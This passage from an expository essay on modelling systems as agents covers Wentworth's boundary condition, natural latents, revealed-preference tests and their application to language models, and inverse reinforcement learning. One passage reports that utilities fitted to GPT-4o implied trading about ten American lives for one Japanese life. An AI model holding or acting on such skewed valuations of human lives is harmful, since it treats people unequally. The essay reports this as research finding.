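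Nothing so far shows that copies cooperate, or that they should. Wentworth says that the system inside the boundary still has to maximise some objective, and that drawing a box around all the instances of a random Python script does not make them do so. Suppose the installer picks program C. Both copies defect, although both would have scored more by cooperating. The boundary around the pair is as good as before, but the pair does not maximise its total score. The same applies to a firm or any other group that someone wants to treat as one agent.

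### Does the shared code affect the outcome?

Wentworth himself raises an objection. The score depends only on the moves, and programs A and B make the same move. A modeller who knows that both copies cooperate already knows the score, so why should she care that they also share a bit of code? His own account of programming in *Public Static* strengthens the objection. A function that sorts a list only has to give the right output for each input, and the steps in between can vary.

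He replies that we may not want the agent to know its own function. If a program could predict its own move, someone could write it to do the opposite of whatever it predicted, and the prediction would be wrong. So we assume the agent doesn't know what it will do, and then the similarity of the code is evidence that the two copies will behave alike.

The four programs show that this reply does not fix the argument. Before the modeller knows the function, exact copies share 2 bits. One of these bits is the function itself, which matters to the score because it is why learning one copy's move reveals the other's. But Wentworth's condition allows the summaries to share information, and prohibits only what the details still share once the summaries are fixed. Here that is the other bit, which has no effect on the score. Wentworth called his reply "hand-wavy" and was not satisfied with it.

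Wentworth wanted a version that did not rely on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a known computation will return. He considered defining an intervention on an agent as throwing away the information about its behaviour and replacing it with other information, but he had not worked this out. A reader doubted that he could avoid logical uncertainty. Wentworth answered that in most everyday uses of abstraction, people lack the details. For example, someone may know that there is a tree over there but not what type it is.

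Shared code does matter when the summary leaves out something that affects the score. Suppose program A crashes if a game starts at midnight, and program B does not. A modeller knows that both copies cooperate and that the game will start at midnight, but not which program they run. If she treats the copies as independent given the function, she puts a 50% chance on exactly one of them crashing. In fact either both crash or neither does. She can fix the model by adding the crash to the summary, but only if she knows about it. So the objection is right when the summary covers everything that affects the score. When nobody is sure that it does, shared code is a good reason to be careful about modelling the copies separately.

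### Matching behaviour without shared code

Wentworth regarded his argument as unfinished, and his other objection to it concerns convergence. Two organisms can evolve the same behaviour without inheriting it from a common ancestor, and two programmers can write different code for the same task. Suppose the installer picks a function at random and then, separately for each machine, picks one of the two programs that compute it. Someone who knows the function learns nothing about one machine's code by reading the other's, so the shared information is 0 bits and a boundary around one program passes the test. Yet the two programs always make the same move, as exact copies do.

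The table gives the shared information for this case and three others. In the second row, the installer copies the first program 90% of the time and otherwise makes a new choice between the two programs with the same function.

| How the second program is chosen | Bits shared | Bits shared given the functions | How often the moves match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 2 | 1 | Always |
| Usually a copy | 1.71 | 0.71 | Always |
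| Picked afresh, same function | 1 | 0 | Always |
| Picked afresh from all four | 0 | 0 | Half the time |

Convergence is the harder objection for anyone hoping to derive functional decision theory from Wentworth's condition. Levinstein and Soares would treat the first three rows alike because both programs compute the same function in each. Under Wentworth's condition, the rows differ according to how much code the programs share.

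Wentworth defers here to Demski's argument that decision theorists should be concerned with agents whose behaviour is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily with agents that just happen to have the same code. The condition handles accidental matches correctly. In the last row, the installer sometimes picks the same program twice, but the shared information is 0 because the two choices are independent. In the third row, however, the machines match for a reason, since one choice of function determined what both would do. The condition doesn't detect this because the connection runs entirely through the summaries. So although a measurement of 1 bit shows a modeller that her boundary cuts through shared code, she can't conclude from 0 bits that she can treat the two programs' choices as separate.

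Some cases fall between copying and convergence. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* considers two agents that use different approximations of the same decision theory. Because the approximations differ, setting the output of one does not set the output of the other, so functional decision theory recommends defecting. The outputs may still be correlated, unless something the agents already know accounts for the correlation. A version of evidential decision theory that takes this into account recommends cooperating if the approximations are similar enough.

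*Boundaries vs Frames* describes two ways to define an agent. One is to list the atoms inside the agent and call everything else the environment. The other is to split each possible state of the world into a state of the agent and a state of the environment. A modeller who wants to treat convergent programs as one agent could use the second, with the shared function as the agent and each machine's way of computing it as part of the environment. The agent is then not any particular collection of parts. Similarly, in *notes on can you control the past*, "you" need not refer to a single physical instance of an algorithm.

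This approach faces the difficulty MacAskill raised with his two calculators, which is that the function a machine computes depends on how we interpret its outputs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm and would then have to count as part of the agent. Wentworth's condition gives no reason to include it, because the match would be an accident.

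But his condition also depends on interpretation. If a modeller used a finer description on which all four programs computed different functions, her summary would identify the program exactly. No other details would be left to share, and a boundary around one exact copy would meet the condition. Any summary that keeps every detail meets it in this way, so the condition is useful only together with a requirement to leave some details out.

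### Does agency depend on where the boundary goes?

If several boundaries are possible, whether something is an agent may depend on somebody's choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and they call these commitments a reference frame.

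The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The person may use the stick to act and to feel things, so we could count it as part of the person, depending on the activity. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, is stricter. It usually treats the objects a robot is working on as part of the environment, even while the robot is gripping them. The survey does count the equipment that carries out an action as part of the agent, so a program that only recommends actions is not a physical agent unless the boundary includes the machinery that carries them out.

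Many things besides agents have unclear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) mentions deserts, mountains and one's own body. Few people would conclude that the observer decides whether something is a mountain. The boundary matters more in an agent model because it can change which behaviour is optimal. Abel and colleagues rely here on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019), which shows that moving the boundary can change the optimal policy but not the expected return of a fixed policy from the start of a task.

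A cleaning robot might have a colour camera and a filter that discards the colour before the rest of the program decides what to do. Half the specks on the floor are dirt, which earn the robot 1 point each if it sucks them up. The other half are beads, which lose it 3 points each, and only their colour distinguishes them from dirt. If the modeller puts the filter in the environment, the robot cannot tell the specks apart. Sucking up everything loses 1 point per speck on average, so the best policy is to leave everything and score 0. If she puts the filter inside the agent, the options include policies that use colour, and the best one sucks up only the dirt and scores 0.5 per speck on average. A robot that leaves everything scores 0 either way, but it is optimal only if the filter is in the environment.

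Abel and colleagues are right that we have to draw a boundary between agent and environment before we can judge whether the agent is optimal. But the robot example doesn't support their claim that the commitments in a reference frame are arbitrary, because we can choose the boundary once we know what the model is for. An engineer who can retrain only the part of the program after the filter should put the filter in the environment, since no policy available to her can use colour. If she can replace the filter, she should put it inside the agent.

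Wentworth's condition restricts the choice further. With four equally likely programs and exact copies, a boundary around one copy loses 1 bit and a boundary around both does not, whatever the modeller prefers. But this result depends on several choices, including the division into parts, the summaries and the modeller's initial uncertainty. A weaker version of the claim is therefore still tenable: the boundary depends on the queries and on what the modeller knows, but some boundaries are still wrong given both. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof or definition of a reference frame, so they have not ruled out this weaker version.

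### What became of the condition

Wentworth kept working on the condition after 2020, though mostly outside decision theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knows his can work out hers.

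They require the parts to be independent given Alice's variable, which is close to the old condition. They also require redundancy, so each part alone must be enough to work out the variable. A variable that meets both requirements is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of the gas. The temperature can be worked out from either chunk, and the chunks' molecular details are independent given the temperature.

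Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent, provided that Bob's variable also makes the parts independent. Bob could use the complete state of either part as his variable, since each trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's variable therefore has to be redundant, meaning that it can be computed from either part alone.

The theorems also allow small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. For the independence requirement, the error is the same conditional mutual information as before, so the agent model of one exact copy has an error of one bit.

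Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their result to decision theory, but the four programs fit their definitions. When the installer independently picks a program with the same function for each machine, the function is a natural latent, because either program reveals it and the two programs are independent once the function is known. When the second program is an exact copy, the function fails the independence requirement, and the natural latent is the whole program. This makes Wentworth's original point more precise, because a summary of everything two exact copies share must include their code, which an agent model leaves out. It also makes the convergence objection look more serious, because the function is the right summary of what two programs share in the case where the 2020 condition gave no reason to group them.

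The theorem does not help Alice choose a boundary, because it assumes that she and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts. How they divide it can matter in practice. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor guarantee, because the proven error grows with the number of parts. Treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another will probably give a much better guarantee.

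In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but says he now focuses mainly on finding the next one. A critical reader replied that he was generalising from too few examples. Wentworth lists the laws relating high-level variables as one of the open problems. Natural latents may help a modeller identify which variables belong in those laws, but may not help much in finding the laws themselves. "The output maximises this objective" is such a law, so a modeller who has found a good boundary around a system still has to find out whether the system maximises anything.

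## Testing the model against observed choices

To test whether a buyer maximises anything, economists record what she buys at different prices and check whether any single utility function could account for all her purchases. They call this approach revealed preference, because someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much.

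In Wentworth's terms, the modeller stipulates the form of optimality, here that the buyer always takes the affordable bundle with the highest utility, and tests whether the resulting model holds. She leaves the utility function open but requires it to stay the same from one purchase to the next, and she holds prices and the budget fixed when comparing options. One buyer's choice hardly affects prices, so causal, evidential and functional decision theorists would normally agree about which bundle is best, and the test therefore cannot settle the dispute between them.

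### The axiom and the theorem

Suppose the modeller has a record of $T$ purchases. In purchase $t$ the buyer faces prices $p_t$ and takes the bundle $x_t$, a list of quantities of each good, so she spends $p_t \cdot x_t$. If another bundle $y$ would have cost no more at those prices, economists say that $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $y$ and write $x_t\,R\,y$. If $y$ would have cost strictly less, they call the preference strict and write $x_t\,P\,y$.

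A record of purchases can conflict with the model only if the modeller assumes something about the utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles maximises her utility whatever she buys. Modellers usually assume that more is better. A buyer who passes over a strictly cheaper bundle must then prefer the one she bought, since otherwise she could have done better by taking the cheaper one and spending the difference.

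The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. There must be no sequence of purchases $t_1, \dots, t_K$ such that

$$x_{t_1}\,R\,x_{t_2}\,R\,\cdots\,R\,x_{t_K} \quad\text{and}\quad x_{t_K}\,P\,x_{t_1}$$

Under the axiom, if a chain of purchases leads from one bundle to another, the buyer must never have bought the last bundle when the first was strictly cheaper. Anyone with a fixed utility function of the assumed kind obeys the axiom, because violating it would make the utility of the first bundle, $x_{t_1}$, greater than itself.

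Afriat's theorem, from 1967, supplies the converse. For any finite record of purchases, three statements are equivalent:

1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that $u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$.
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives each purchased bundle at least as much utility as every other bundle the buyer could have afforded at the time.

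The inequalities show how to build the utility function. Read $u_t$ as the utility of purchase $t$ and $\lambda_t$ as the value of an extra unit of money at that point, and define

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\,u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)\,\right]$$

The inequalities guarantee that $U(x_t) = u_t$. Any bundle that the buyer could have afforded in purchase $t$ costs no more than $x_t$, so the bracketed term for that purchase is at most $u_t$, and therefore so is the bundle's utility. A computer can search for suitable numbers by linear programming, so the test is easy to run.

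*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to Samuelson's weaker version of 1938, which Houthakker extended to chains of purchases in 1950. Afriat showed that GARP captures everything utility maximisation implies for a finite record of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes such tests for AI systems, emphasises that once a record passes, no further test of the same choices can show them to be inconsistent with utility maximisation. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) notes that even assuming concavity, which roughly means that the buyer likes mixtures at least as much as extremes, adds nothing testable.

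Passing the test shows that a buyer could be maximising something, but many different objectives may fit her choices. For example, a buyer with 8 to spend might choose (2, 4), meaning 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, at prices (2, 1), and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 10, so she could not have bought it, and her choices do not show that either bundle is at least as good as the other. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), whenever the data do not show that one bundle is at least as good as another, some preference ordering that fits the data ranks the other one higher. Her choices therefore fit an ordering that ranks (2, 4) higher as well as one that ranks (4, 2) higher.

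### A buyer who fails

Now suppose that the buyer has 10 to spend each time and takes the bundles the other way round.

| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Both times, she could have bought the other bundle for 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. Afriat's inequalities also fail, because they would require $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding these gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

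She may still have a reason for buying more of whichever good is more expensive, such as taking price as a sign of quality. The record rules out only a fixed utility function that depends on the quantities alone.

A yes-or-no test treats this buyer in the same way as one who once lost a penny through a slip. Afriat later proposed a measure of how serious the violations are, the critical cost efficiency index. Pick a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and count $x_t$ as revealed preferred to $y$ only if

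$$e\,(p_t \cdot x_t) \ge p_t \cdot y$$

Lowering $e$ discards comparisons in which the buyer passed up only a small saving. The index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which no violation remains.

In the example, each bundle counts as revealed preferred to the other if $10e \ge 8$. For any $e$ above 0.8, both preferences are strict, so the violation remains. At 0.8 the two sides are equal, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists often interpret as the consumer wasting up to 20% of her budget. If a trader could buy the bundle she doesn't choose for 8 at each set of prices, and sell it to her for 10 when the prices change, the trader would make 4 on her total spending of 20.

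The index depends only on the worst cycle in the record, so this buyer would still score 0.8 after a hundred further purchases that created no worse one. It can also miss a violation. If she had bought (3, 4) for 11 at prices (1, 2), that bundle would have cost 10 at the earlier prices, the same as the (4, 2) she bought then. Her choices would still violate GARP, because (4, 2) cost only 8 when she chose (3, 4). But any $e$ below 1 removes the tie and breaks the cycle, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the buyer spends her whole budget. Indices based on how much money a trader could extract from the buyer do not miss these violations, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

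### How often a random chooser would pass

Most people who picked a bundle at random in this example would have passed the test. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed judging the power of a revealed preference test by how often someone who picks a random point on each budget line would fail it.

With 10 to spend at prices (2, 1), the buyer can buy up to 5 units of the first good. Her bundle would cost less than 10 at prices (1, 2) only if it contained more than 3⅓ of those units, which is true of a third of her budget line. By symmetry, the same fraction applies to the other budget. A violation requires both purchases to fall in these ranges, so a random chooser fails with probability 1/9 and passes about 89% of the time. When she fails, her index averages 5/6, so her mean index is $1 - \tfrac19 \times \tfrac16$, or about 0.98. An index close to 1 may therefore mean very little,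 and a modeller should not compare scores from experiments with different budgets.

Selten's measure of predictive success makes a similar correction for a whole group. It subtracts the share of possible behaviour that a theory allows, $a$, from the share of observed behaviour that fits it, $r$:

$$m = r - a$$

Here $a$ is 8/9. If every buyer in a sample passes, $m$ is only 0.11. If 80% pass, $m$ is −0.09, which means the buyers fit the theory less often than random choosers would.

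Using more budgets, and budgets that cross, makes the test harder to pass by chance. If the prices are (2, 1) both times and only the amount to spend changes, nobody can fail. Years of household data may therefore be uninformative if incomes rise while relative prices stay much the same. With ten pairs of budgets like those in the example, a random chooser passes every within-pair comparison with probability $(8/9)^{10}$, or about 31%. Comparing purchases across pairs would catch more random choosers.

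Explaining choices better than random choice does is only weak evidence for the model, though. Someone who follows a simple rule can pass a demanding test without weighing anything up, and many different objectives may fit the same choices equally well.

### Dutch households

To find out how consistent ordinary people are, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran an experiment that 1,182 adults completed, all members of an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, choosing from a budget line that the computer drew at random. Only one account would pay out, with a 50% chance for each. Subjects learned the results only at the end, when the computer selected one decision and they received €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

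The mean efficiency index was 0.881. An earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley had found a mean of 0.954, even though its 50 budgets made the test more stringent. In the Dutch sample, older subjects scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones on average, people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes, people with less education 2.6 points lower than those with more, and women 2.4 points lower than men. Consistency was largely unrelated to attitudes to risk, which Choi and colleagues measured by the share of points subjects put in the cheaper account.

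The researchers also found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. The main estimate uses 517 households. Also allowing for earlier income, which was available for 449 of them, barely changed the association. Choi and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the score reflects a decision-making ability that matters outside the laboratory. That is plausible, but the study is observational, and something unmeasured, such as patience with tedious tasks, might raise both the score and the wealth.

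A low score also has several possible causes, which the index alone doesn't distinguish. Subjects may click the wrong option by mistake, or use a rule of thumb to save effort. Their utility may also depend on something that changes between decisions, such as the payoff they regard as normal.

A high score also doesn't show that a subject chose well. A subject who always puts every point in the first account scores a perfect 1, because she acts as if only that account mattered. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so she would do better to put everything in the cheaper one. To detect this, the researchers added a mirror image of each decision, with the two prices and the two quantities swapped, and tested all 50 decisions together. The two purchases in the worked example are mirror images, so a subject who took (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and made no other choice would pass on her own data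 but score 0.8 on the combined data.

Adding the mirror images lowered the mean index from 0.881 to 0.733. Some drop was expected, since adding decisions can never raise the index. The combined test is also stricter because it assumes that subjects care only about how likely each payoff is, not which account it comes from. That assumption is reasonable here, but it is a claim about the subjects' objective, which GARP alone leaves open.

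### Language models and budgets

Researchers have since given similar tests to language models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to divide 100 points between two goods at different prices. The decisions concerned risk, time, sharing with other people, and food. The mean efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in comparable experiments.

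Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for their purpose, but notes that they used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He expects richer tests to be more demanding, and they would be easy to run because a language model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. The original results already showed a sign of fragility. The published version of *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* reports that the framing of the questions affected GPT's performance, while demographic details in the prompt and the randomness setting did not.

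Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. It adds that the classical theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, and that in text-only experiments the experimenters have to decide what counts as a budget and a purchase.

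Modellers also have to decide what counts as the agent. If a language model makes different choices when it is given a different role, a modeller can treat the language model alone as the agent and conclude that it is inconsistent. Or she can treat the language model and its prompt together as the agent, and look for a separate utility function for each role. Andrews recommends keeping the same role throughout each batch of questions and testing consistency within the batch. This is sensible if people will use the system with the same prompt, but a pass then supports an agent model only of the language model with that prompt.

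### Language models and pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, dropped the budgets and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility model to the answers. In this model the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around a mean $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. To compare $x$ with another outcome $y$, the researchers divide the gap between the means by the combined spread:

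$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability that the language model picks $x$ is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. The language model should pick the better outcome more reliably as the gap between the means grows. This notion of optimality is looser than Afriat's because it allows for noise.

The fit improved as models grew more capable. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes (choosing $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$) fell below 1%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so this test has some power to detect random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This check is useful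 because consistency among forced choices might reflect only a habit of answering such questions.

The researchers tested how sensitive GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were to wording. They translated and rephrased the questions, added typing errors, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long passages of software engineering text. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

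The order of the options mattered more. When the choice was between \$3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever of them was option A. With \$10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with \$1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues infer that a model always answers "A" to express indifference when it has to pick something, and they score such cases as 50–50. They support this by showing that utility models predict new comparisons much better when the answers are averaged over the two orders.

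Averaging would also help if GPT-4o had a slight bias towards "A" that decided close comparisons. A stricter test of indifference would vary the sum a little. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at \$2,500 and again at \$3,500, it could not be indifferent between the car and both sums, assuming it prefers more money to less. The published example doesn't include nearby amounts like these.

Andrews would treat sensitivity to wording differently, by describing the same problem in several ways and counting any resulting violations against the model. Averaging is reasonable for finding out which outcomes a model favours overall. But predicting its next answer requires knowing the wording and the order, and a utility function defined over outcomes includes neither.

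### Small improvements to an option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test the claim of coherence more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. If a model picks A over B, and an improved version of A over A, it should also pick the improved version over B. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each set of seven ran from worst to best, and 100 of 146 sets passed.

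The researchers compared each version of a statement with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. Against any one of these, a coherent model should choose the stronger versions at least as often as the weaker ones. Across 16 model configurations, the share of choices rose with the strength of the version, without any reversal, in only 59.5% of cases on average. Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. Ambiguous wording does not explain the failures, because models picked the stronger version 97.3% of the time when asked to compare two versions of the same statement directly.

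Larger models did not consistently score higher, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, including the smallest, which rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. But it lowered the score of the hybrid version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

A single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, even though a curve that never falls fitted the results closely on average. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its score never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best record on this measure but the smallest share of cases with a statistically reliable upward trend (58%), so some of its passes may come from answers that never changed.

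Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the strength of a statement helped to predict held-out choices, and it did for about 95% of the sets. So a fitted utility function probably predicts the general direction of a model's choices well, but a modeller should be much more careful about using it to predict the effect of a small improvement.

None of these tests shows that a language model maximises expected utility the way the person with the boat was supposed to. GARP does not involve probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models assigned gambles utilities closer to the expected utility of the prizes. Echenique and Saito give a stricter condition for whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could together explain a finite record of bets. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models' choices.

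### From one kind of situation to another

Past choices allow some predictions if the utility function stays the same. Suppose a buyer has taken (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and now has 10 to spend at prices (1, 2). The old bundle would cost her only 8, so whatever she buys this time must be better. It must therefore have been too expensive for her the first time, which means she has to buy more than 3⅓ units of the first good, out of a possible 10. The model excludes a third of the new budget line but does not predict where on the rest of it she will choose. Further purchases would narrow the range.

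Afriat's theorem gives no reason to expect the same utility function to apply in a different kind of situation, and the language model results suggest that the modeller should not assume it will. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed the graded test in 90% of cases about life and species but 10% of those about religion, so generalizing from the first topic to the second would have been badly wrong.

The Dutch study offers some evidence that consistency carries over outside the experiment, since people who made consistent choices about points also tended to have more wealth. This pattern is an average across households and does not imply that a given household saves according to the utility function that fits its choices between two accounts. The researchers did not test that.

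Designers also face the problem that a system can carry over a bad objective perfectly well. Andrews stresses that a model may satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. For instance, the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A defender of the optimality-first view can fairly say that consistency, however complete, would not make this the right objective.

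A modeller who wants to use one agent model to predict choices in two situations can pool the choices and test them together. If the buyer in the worked example made one purchase in a shop and the other online, each would pass on its own, because one purchase cannot form a cycle, but the pooled record would score 0.8. The modeller could keep a separate utility function for each setting, with a scope condition attached, but she could not use the function for one setting to predict purchases in the other. Pooling works here because the same goods are on sale in both places. If two situations have no options in common, as with groceries and questions about religion, choices in one cannot contradict choices in the other, and the modeller needs another reason to think that the same objective is at work in both.

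## Comparing the agent model with other explanations

Every behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a chess program moves its leftmost pawn whenever it can. A modeller could say that moving this pawn is its objective, which makes all those moves optimal. She could also say that the program gives every outcome the same utility, in which case any move would fit her model. The consistency tests for buyers exclude such objectives through the assumption that more is better. Someone who studies a robot, an animal or a language model often can't make such a simple assumption, but she can test whether the agent model predicts behaviour better than explanations without objectives.

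### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a system's objective from its behaviour. They usually write the objective as a reward function, which gives each step a number, and look for one that makes the observed policy optimal or nearly so. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) says that Ng and Russell already recognised that many reward functions fit the same policy. They also worked out which reward functions fit when the policy is optimal and the reward depends only on the current state.

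Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as when doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Other ambiguity disappears with more observation. If a robot crosses a room to a charger under a window, a modeller can move the charger to find out which of the two it was heading for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation removes, which arises when the modeller does not know how well the system pursues its objective.

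Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a rule that turns reward functions into policies, and it contains all of the system's skill and all of its biases. The pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function fits any policy when paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ regardless of the reward. A chess program that plays well could therefore be any of the following:

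- a program that wants to win and plans well
- a program that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose
- a program that wants nothing and makes these moves anyway
- a program that wants to make exactly these moves and looks only one step ahead

All four descriptions give the same move in every position. Setting up unusual positions would not distinguish between them, because the policy covers those positions too.

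Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair does not solve this problem. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any pair that fits is enough to compute the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth descriptions add very little to the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The second is about as complex as the first, because it only reverses two signs. Even if the shortest way to write the policy is "search for the winning move", the odd descriptions can include that same code, so the sensible one is at best as simple as they are.

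Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible description of a person to be more complex than the odd ones. It would have to specify every bias, including how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This claim is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. They prove the rest of their argument for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

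They conclude that inferring an objective requires "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which we cannot get from observation. An abstraction-first modeller makes such an assumption when she takes the program to pick the best move apart from occasional slips. This rules out the second description, but if she only wants to predict the program's moves, it doesn't matter whether she was right to rule it out.

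Someone who wants to help the player, however, has to defend the assumption as well as stipulate it, because a player who wants to win and one who wants to lose need opposite advice. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the evidence makes that policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### When the assumption about optimality is wrong

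The most common assumption in this field is noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose well and make large mistakes less often than small ones. In its standard form, the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ depend on the difference in their values:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\,u(a)-u(b)}$$

A weak chess player wants to win but tends to overlook backward knight moves. In ten positions such a move would win a queen without losing anything in return, and he plays it once. The formula implies that he values leaving the queen more than taking it, by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units. Watching him for longer would only make the modeller more confident of this. If she also sees him capture queens with other pieces, a single value for winning a queen will be too low for those positions and too high for the knight positions.

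Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. Random slips are less of a problem because the formula already allows for them. Skalse and Abate give two more examples of systematic error. Most methods assume that people discount delayed rewards at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that people often violate both assumptions.

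According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that wrong assumptions about behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the assumptions improve. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that misjudging which options a person had can be catastrophic. The knight example is partly an error of this kind, since the player never considered the capture. Skalse and Abate also derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred reward becomes wrong. An abstraction-first modeller can use these as scope conditions for inferring an objective, which can fail even where the model still predicts well.

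### Agents and devices

One direct reply to the charge of triviality is to compare the agent model with a rival description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system both as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, which optimises some function. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of the numbers in its network. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

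They then apply Bayes' rule. Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed moves, and $M_d$ the probability that the device descriptions give to them. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Suppose a robot makes ten moves, each either toward its charger or away from it, and nine are toward it. On the agent model, the robot is heading for the charger and has a 10% chance of erring on each move, so the probability of this sequence is $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. If the robot moves at random, the probability is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. The sequence is therefore about 40 times as likely on the agent model. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the agent model rises from 50% to about 98%.

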